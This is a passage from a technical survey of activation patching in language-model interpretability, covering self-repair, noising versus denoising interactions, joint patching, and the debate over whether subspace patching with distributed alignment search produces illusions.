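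Backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether their scores stayed similar. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes, left only small gaps. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model could do the task in ways the circuit didn't include. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes removing the known heads first, then ranking the others by how much the effect of ablating each one has grown. Adding the heads found this way to an incomplete IOI circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

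### Self-repair in other models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested the dropout explanation on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though we might expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

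They traced the difference to two responses. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Deeper in, the MLPs accounted for more of the response, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it. Self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

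Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but resampling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but its size varied widely, even for a single head. It could be absent on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, so that ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

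Rushing and Nanda think partial repair does limited harm to circuit discovery, since researchers mainly need to know whether a component belongs in the circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* makes a similar point: if a backup restores 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually visible. Repair is more likely to mislead researchers about components of borderline importance, because these may be repaired differently from others.

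### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair happens without any later head or neuron changing its output. Before a transformer converts the final residual stream into logits, a step called layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation in the last layer changes this factor from S to S′, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

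Suppose the correct token leads a competitor by 10 logits and one head supplies 0.5 logits of that lead. If removing the head shortens the stream so that S/S′ = 1.02, the same formula gives a new lead of 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The lead falls by 0.31 logits instead of 0.5 because the contributions left in the stream are scaled up by 2%.

Ablating a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream because heads that favour the same token write in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, chosen as a clear example, on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The LayerNorm scaling factor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The choice of ablation therefore affects how much self-repair a researcher sees.

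Across models, they estimate that this rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat the number as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

They also found that a small number of neurons often did much of the repair in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

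### Normal computation or a response to ablation?

Self-repair may be largely a side effect of the intervention. McGrath and colleagues point out that it protects a model against damage it never meets in use, which seems a waste of parameters. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would make robustness useful during training. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but the rescaling result made them doubt this, because normalisation is only responding to the ablation's reduction of the residual stream's norm. They suspect that other cases will also turn out to be uninteresting consequences of pushing a model off distribution. They suggest freezing the normalisation factor or avoiding zero ablation to reduce the problem.

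The later components may instead be doing what they ordinarily do. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, on text like the model's training data. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's score, which raises the probability of "war". McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour copy suppression and attribute 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text to it.

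The same behaviour produces self-repair in the IOI task. Normally the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads lower that name's score. When researchers ablate the name movers, the negative heads have much less to suppress. The two negative heads account for 39% of the repair by later attention heads, even though neither has taken over the ablated heads' function.

This can mislead. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the definition above counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair generally works this way, with the opposition already present in the intact model and removed when its target is ablated.

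There is evidence of such opposition in unaltered models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. When they scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's correction rose or fell with it. They warn that the extreme settings create states the model never reaches normally. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI results.

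Opposition doesn't explain heads that begin to do something new. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer refines a running guess at the answer, so if one head fails to do a task, later heads can still detect that it needs doing. In support, they note that backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text. They also found that the backups began copying when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But that test skips all the heads and MLPs in between, so it is itself a drastic intervention. And some heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to have backups.

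*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates two responses to ablation in Pythia-410M, using heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Fully ablating these retrieval heads made selected backup heads contribute more. Removing the retrieval heads' output only from the later heads' inputs did not have this effect, but it did make copy-suppression heads suppress less. Copy-suppression heads seem to react directly to the output they suppress, whereas the backup heads seem to respond to some other consequence of the ablation.

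Neither reading therefore covers every mechanism. Copy suppression is clearly ordinary computation, but the evidence is weaker for backup heads. Even where repair is ordinary computation, the total effect of an ablation includes the adjustments made by later layers, so it can't be taken as the component's contribution to the original output.

### Noising and denoising

In activation patching, noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Denoising one component at a time can miss components that the model needs together to produce an answer. If either of two components is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, so noising can understate the importance of heads that have backups.

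Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the gap between the two directions into a measurable quantity. Write Y(rest, component) for the output when the component has its value from one prompt and everything that bypasses it comes from the same prompt or the other one. Later layers compute from whatever mixture they receive. Noising measures the natural indirect effect:

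NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted).

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted).

Both replace the component's corrupted value with its clean one, but the first does so in a clean model and the second in a corrupted model. The difference between them is the interaction:

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

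Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT, where INT is the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

Here is an invented example for one head, with the logit difference as the output.

| Rest of the model | Head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3.5 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 3.2 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 2.6 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |

The NIE is 3.5 − 3.2 = 0.3, and the PIE is 2.6 − 0 = 2.6, so INT is 0.3 − 2.6 = −2.3. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that the head is almost irrelevant, while one who used only denoising would conclude that it produces most of the answer.

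These values are close to the real ones for head 9.9, a name mover. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt.

| Head | Role | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | 1.236 |
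| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | 0.365 |

Head 9.6 appears to harm performance when measured by noising, although it ranks second among all heads when measured by denoising. Copy suppression may explain part of this difference. A negative head can lower the score of "Mary" only if that name appears earlier in the text, and the corrupted prompt doesn't contain it. Negative heads would therefore counteract the name movers' output in the clean run but not in the corrupted one.

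Conversely, denoising misses heads 8.6 and 5.5, which noising ranks first and second. These heads help to signal which name occurred twice, and that signal alone does little for a prompt with three different names.

The PIE depends on context because it measures the component inside a corrupted run, so the word "pure" is misleading if it is taken to mean that the PIE is the component's real effect and that INT contaminates the NIE. The NIE at least starts from the right state for studying what a head does on the clean prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the size and sign of INT as clues to how a component works with others, and they don't recommend removing it. Many of these values also vary greatly between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than its average.

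### When the interaction is large

Suppose later layers multiply the component's output m by the output b of the rest, so that Y = mb. Substituting the four combinations gives

INT = (m_clean − m_corrupted) × (b_clean − b_corrupted).

Halving either change halves the interaction. If later layers instead respond additively, with Y = f(m) + g(b), all the terms cancel and INT is zero however large the changes are. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks in general, INT is the product of the change in the component, the change in the rest, and the average curvature of the later computation between the four states. They also moved the patched activations of six IOI heads gradually from clean to corrupted values, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

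This explains why closely matched prompts give more consistent results. The table shows how well noising and denoising agree on the ranking of heads, where 1 means the same order.

| Model | Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small | Gender bias | 0.603 |
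| GPT-2 small | Completing a range of years | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | IOI, unrelated names | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Completing a range of years | 0.10 |

The lowest figures may overstate the disagreement, because the ranking includes many heads with almost no effect, whose order hardly matters. But the changes among the circuit's own heads are too large to dismiss for this reason.

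Choosing the closest possible prompt can leave some components untested. Swapping the names still leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so the induction heads' signal that a name occurred twice changes little. Noising with that corruption would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. The two measures therefore agree partly because the corruption doesn't test the components that cause them to disagree.

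A large INT can also be an artifact. An earlier section described a unit that computes |a − b|, where a and b are always equal on real inputs. If both are 6 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, the unit outputs 0 in both ordinary runs and 2 in both mixed runs, so the NIE is −2, the PIE is 2 and INT is −4. This interaction comes entirely from combinations of a and b that no real input produces. A researcher can use INT to detect that context matters, but not to determine whether that context ever occurs on real inputs.

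Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured INT in 129 small programs compiled into transformers with Tracr. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add. A circuit-finding method can therefore do well on such networks without handling interactions as large as those in GPT-2.

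### Removing heads in groups

Interactions also arise among the components that researchers ablate together. For two components A and B, the effect of ablating both is

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT, the cross-interaction, is how much A's effect grows once B has gone. In the circuit for completing a range of years, ablating one early MLP layer lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Larger groups have further terms for every set of three or more, so a full account of 26 heads would involve about 67 million interactions.

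In these measurements, three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Removing the name movers does change other backup heads, raising the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of head 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24. Wang and colleagues had picked the heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation, which would also select heads that were contributing all along.

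Head 10.7's effect goes from −1.25 to 0.27 when the name movers are removed. This shift of about 1.5 is larger than the combined shift of all eight backup heads, which is roughly 1.06. The effects of single heads don't add up exactly, but the comparison suggests that much of the original "backup" behaviour was a loss of opposition to the correct answer.

Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with values from the corrupted prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing just the circuit's heads had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads while the circuit was intact lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so those heads normally help the model. Once the circuit has been ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raised the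 logit difference by 1.08.

This may happen because ablating only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which may also explain the similar result from Shi and colleagues. A score for ablating a circuit can thus include damage from conflict with the heads left in place.

### Patching two heads together

Suppose a researcher patches head B and finds that it adds 0.5 to the logit difference. Patching one head at a time doesn't usually show whether B would still add 0.5 if an earlier head, A, had a different output. When the researcher changes only A, B recomputes its output, so they never see A's new output combined with an output they chose for B.

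Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show how much changing one head at a time can conceal. They consider an idealised pair of heads, A and B, whose outputs are single numbers, with B's output recomputed as a linear function of A's. Changing one head at a time reaches only two lines in the plane of possible states, so adding a term that is zero on both lines to an explanation doesn't change its predictions about those experiments. If explanations can be any cubic polynomial of the two outputs, the experiments cannot detect 30% of the dimensions in the space of explanations. With five heads, the share is 71.4%.

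Their remedy is joint patching, which sets both outputs at once. The test needs four runs. Let u and v be replacement outputs for A and B, and let 0 mean that a head keeps its clean output. Then

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

T is zero exactly when replacing B has the same effect before and after the change to A. It has the same form as INT, but it compares two specific heads instead of one component and everything that bypasses it. The run Y(u, 0) also requires intervening on B, because the experimenter has to hold B at its clean value while A changes.

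Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. They paired four S-inhibition heads with three name movers on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 combinations passed their checks. Each had 256 joint states. In the median combination, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over the states), so the evidence from patching the name mover alone held up well. The largest change within each combination had a median of 17.4%.

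This would have been hard to predict from single-head experiments. A cubic model fitted to their results missed T by a median of 7.45 logits, whereas guessing zero missed by 0.010.

The small interaction is consistent with the large ones that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. S-inhibition heads matter mainly because they change where the name movers attend, and therefore what the name movers output. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output, so the S-inhibition heads could not change it. They tested only whether the rest of the model combines the two outputs additively, and it nearly does.

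Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight other templates. The results met both criteria for a small effect in all eight templates, though the limits were fairly generous. The comparison with control heads, which have no known role in the task, was inconclusive because most of the control interactions were too small to separate clearly from numerical rounding error. The registered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

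## The dispute over subspace patching

Most of the experiments so far replaced a component's whole output. But a network may store a variable along a direction that involves many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions within an activation. They usually train these directions, and patching a trained direction can change the output more than replacing the whole activation does. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether such a result reveals how the network works.

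### How DAS finds a direction

The dispute centres on distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). They illustrate it with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. The values of its two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, are the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "yes" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8.

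Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and want to replace only the first input with its value from a run on (1, 1). The answer should become "yes". Copying h₁ gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "no". But if we first undo the rotation, the two coordinates are the two inputs. Copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer becomes "yes".

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it by gradient descent, adjusting it so that the network's output after each swap matches the output of a proposed algorithm. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce a match. Geiger and colleagues tested a small network that receives two pairs of items and judges whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found directions for the two comparisons with an accuracy of 100%.

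Even a perfect score doesn't prove what a direction represents. In a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, DAS also scored 100% for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Geiger and colleagues could break this representation down into the identities of the two words, so the model didn't need to store the relation separately.

### Two idle directions that work together

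Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a more serious problem in which a patch can combine two directions that don't carry the signal in normal runs and still change the output as predicted. One direction is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but stays the same from input to input.

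Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. On input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5.

| What we patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
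| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The single direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The halfway direction is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along it by 4/√2, entirely because of h₁. The patch adds this difference along v, which raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each. The change in h₁ has no effect on the output, but h₂, which is 0 on every real input, is now 2 and adds 4 to the output. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that v stores the input as well as h₃ does.

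An equal mixture of the two directions gives the strongest effect. If v lies at an angle α from the disconnected direction towards the dormant one, the patch picks up a share cos α of the difference and puts a share sin α of the result into the dormant direction. The change along the dormant direction is therefore proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A training procedure that rewards larger changes in the output will tend to find such mixtures where they exist.

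### A direction in an MLP layer

To look for the same pattern in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name movers, which respond to it. Wang and colleagues had found no important role for this MLP. It also has many disconnected directions. Its 3,072 hidden neurons write to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect the layer's output.

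They trained DAS to find one direction in these hidden activations that would make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the other order. They trained a second direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. The table gives the average percentage fall in the logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

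| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Share of answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

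The negative sign in the first row means that patching the whole MLP activation slightly *increased* the model's preference for the correct name. Patching one direction within the same activation removed nearly half of that preference, and most of this effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. On ordinary sentences, the MLP's contribution to the signal that the name movers read depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended strongly on the order and pointed the opposite way.

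This also happened with more than one dimension. Patching a trained 100-dimensional subspace lowered the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% when Makelov and colleagues patched the disconnected and connected parts of each direction separately. In another test, they trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had, although random weights contain no learned information about names. They concluded that the effect depends on the layer's position in the network and hardly at all on what the layer computes.

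Makelov and colleagues accepted the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model's computation. It kept most of its effect after they removed the part that the name movers ignore, and only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values to it for the two name orders. It was also close to the direction in which a small change most shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Its location also helps, because everything that earlier layers contribute at the final token passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch there as it can bypass an MLP. They therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking which components write to and read from the direction it finds.

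### Editing a fact where it is not stored

The same reasoning may explain a puzzle about editing facts. Meng and colleagues changed a fact in GPT-2 XL by altering the output weights W of one MLP layer. Their edit has rank one, meaning that it adds the product of two vectors, a and b:

W′ = W + abᵀ, so W′x = Wx + (b · x)a.

The edit adds the vector a to the layer's output, in proportion to how far the activation x extends along b. Patching from a source activation s along one direction v has a similar form, since it adds

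(v · s − v · x)Wv.

Makelov and colleagues show that for every one-direction patch at a given token, there is a rank-one edit that changes the MLP's output there in the same way. The edit is permanent and applies to every token, but in their tests the edited and patched models gave nearly the same predictions. A patch can only approximate a given rank-one edit, because the patch direction v has unit length, which limits the patch's strength. When they removed this limit and set the source activation to zero, the resulting intervention closely approximated Meng and colleagues' edits in layers 20 to 35 of 48, and it depended almost entirely on disconnected directions. Without them, it achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

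In 2023, Hase and colleagues reported that such edits succeed even in layers where causal tracing doesn't detect the fact. We should expect this if most MLP layers contain a usable dormant direction, because the edit can create a new route to the answer without using the old one. This is acceptable for an edit, which is supposed to change the model, but it is a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the layer stored the fact. The dormant-direction explanation is plausible but incomplete, because even if an edit can work this way, the layer may also store something about the fact.

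### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. The directions along which activations vary across real inputs need not be ones that later layers use, so a good description of that variation will usually include something that later layers ignore. The researchers agree that the MLP effect will be common, but call it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

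They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, they split the accepted direction, h₃, into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the unit that carries the signal.

This result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because its readable part points the same way, along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network,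 where the output depends on only one direction. The layer in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions that affect its output, so two trained directions needn't have the same readable part, and the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is more informative.

They also object to the experiments. They consider a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers a failed search, and note that they routinely found accuracies around 85% in earlier work with DAS. They add that the logit difference can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's behaviour barely changes.

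In the IOI experiment, however, the average logit difference was about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues also point out that four heads send the position signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. The reply by Wu and colleagues contains evidence for this. When they ran DAS on single heads in layer 8, every head had an accuracy of 0%, including the two S-inhibition heads, and they concluded that the information was spread over several heads. An accuracy near zero therefore can't show that a component is irrelevant.

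Their criticism of another experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to swap facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that the experiment tests only the trivial algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", and that a direction trained on one pair would probably not work for any other. DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones, as it was for the IOI task.

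### What the two sides disagree about

Wu and colleagues do not dispute the measurements. When they repeated the IOI experiment, they got accuracies of about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, close to the original figures. Geiger, who was first author on the DAS paper and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the illusion paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

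One disagreement is over what counts as an illusion. In the three-unit network, we can describe the hidden units with different axes, so that the illusory direction carries the signal and h₃ becomes part of the background. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and say the labels are artificial in that example. In a transformer, a similar change of axes would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of other components. They think this would make explanations worse, because attention heads and MLP layers have been found to do different kinds of work. Wu and colleagues don't treat component boundaries as special and are willing to accept any direction along which real activations vary.

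A second reading is that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel. In the three-unit network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 4 to the output, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts 4, and patching along both has no effect. Makelov and colleagues admit that their experiments cannot strictly rule out this reading for any given layer. They find it unlikely because suitable directions should exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the layer's weights are random, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

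The two sides disagree less about how common the effect is than their papers' titles suggest. Both expect it to be widespread, for mathematical reasons. Wu and colleagues doubt only that the two experiments demonstrated it in real language models.

### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask why patching a learned part of an activation should ever have more effect than patching the whole. They use whole-state patching as their reference, which is ordinary activation patching applied to the entire activation at the same place. It involves no training, so no training objective can inflate its effect.

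Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let w record how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. To first order, that is, if we treat the later computation as linear over the range of the patch, the effects are

whole state: w · Δ

one direction d: (w · d)(d · Δ).

If we split the space into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one separately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the three-unit network, Δ = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1). The directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the whole-state effect of 4.

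A single direction can do better still. The largest possible effect for one pair of inputs is

½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|),

and the direction that achieves it lies midway between w and Δ. For the three-unit network this comes to about 8.3, so the patched output would be 9.3, when the run we copied from gave only 5. Such a direction doesn't isolate the variable better than h₃ does. It just leaves out the changes that would have pulled the output back.

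Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested the theory at the last layer's output for the final token, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this the total effect, T. On a task in which Qwen2.5-0.5B judges film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", DAS changed the model's preference between "great" and "terrible" by 3.0T. Across this model and five other small ones, the change ranged from 2.0T to 4.8T.

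They then trained DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models. With the usual cross-entropy objective, which rewards making the new answer more probable, DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some single direction could reliably do so. They repeated the training with the same models, data and starting directions, but with an objective that penalised any deviation from T. The trained directions ended up a median of 3.0% away from T, so the cross-entropy objective accounts for most of the excess.

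The size of the possible excess was also largely predictable before training. For tasks with two possible answers, it depends on the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output reads:

largest effect / T = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The median angle was 79.7 degrees, at which the formula gives 3.3. This prediction was typically within 2 to 6% of the largest effect found by searching.

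The theory is less exact earlier in the network, but the pattern persists. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change in the input could reach. At 4,300 places, DAS had a significant positive effect and whole-state patching did not, though most of these effects were small (median 0.04T).

Much of the excess came from changes in where later heads attended. In the film review, copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09T, while DAS had an effect of 0.86T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention patterns at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09T. Across all places, holding them fixed removed 58% of the excess. A learned patch never moves the activation further than whole-state patching does, so checking the size of the change would not reveal the problem.

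Replacing the objective also helps here, but only with the right target. Training a direction to match T still produced too large an effect, because most single places contribute only part of T. Training it to match the whole-state effect at that place came close. Such a direction can't provide independent evidence of how large the effect should be, because the researcher has already specified the size in the objective.

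They recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that reference. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the place.
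3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

In every case, they also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed.

In CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this lead came from effects larger than whole states produce in the same places, so it doesn't show that DAS locates variables better. They also reran a published sentiment direction that had scored 109.8%, where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. Their rerun gave 114.7%, but the uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4% includes 100%, so it doesn't establish that the direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching.

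### What the comparison settles

The MLP direction in the IOI experiment clearly fails the third step, because patching it has an effect of 46.7% while patching the whole activation has an effect of −8%. Copying everything the MLP normally computes does not move the answer towards the other name, so the direction's success is not evidence that GPT-2 small uses this layer to pass on the position signal. This result supports Makelov and colleagues on the practical point.

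But the comparison also raises a question about the trained direction they accepted in the residual stream, which had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The direction is probably still the right one, because the S-inhibition heads write to it and the name movers read it, but the size of its effect is no reason to prefer it.

The comparison would also have missed the original illusion. In the three-unit network, patching the illusory direction changes the output by 4, as does patching h₃ or the whole hidden state, so no effect exceeds the reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that their check measures only the size of an effect, while Makelov and colleagues define an illusion by how the effect arises.

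The comparison also can't distinguish a layer that carries no signal from one with two signals that cancel, because copying the whole state gives only the net effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz treat it as a matter of interpretation whether an effect that the network doesn't normally produce is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues argue, evidence of latent structure. Settling this would require knowing whether any real input activates the dormant direction, which neither side tested.

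Whole-state patching can also produce unusual states when it covers only part of a layer. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at just the adjective and the verb of a film review produced about 120% of the total effect. Whole-state patching is a good reference for how much training has inflated an effect, but it doesn't guarantee natural behaviour.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

These results all concern linear DAS, which can only rotate an activation before swapping coordinates. Some variables may be stored in more complicated ways, and Grant and colleagues define DAS broadly enough to allow any learnable invertible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a successful alignment is almost uninformative when the map is unrestricted.

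They prove that, under a few assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some invertible map aligns the two. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has an activation that leads to it. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can work out the values of the algorithm's variables from it, even if the network never computes them. After a swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts.

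The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. For the IOI task, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and tested a simple algorithm that records whether the two names appear in the same order in both clauses. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the task of comparing two pairs of items, a nonlinear map reached over 80% in an untrained network, while linear DAS had originally scored 100% in a trained one.

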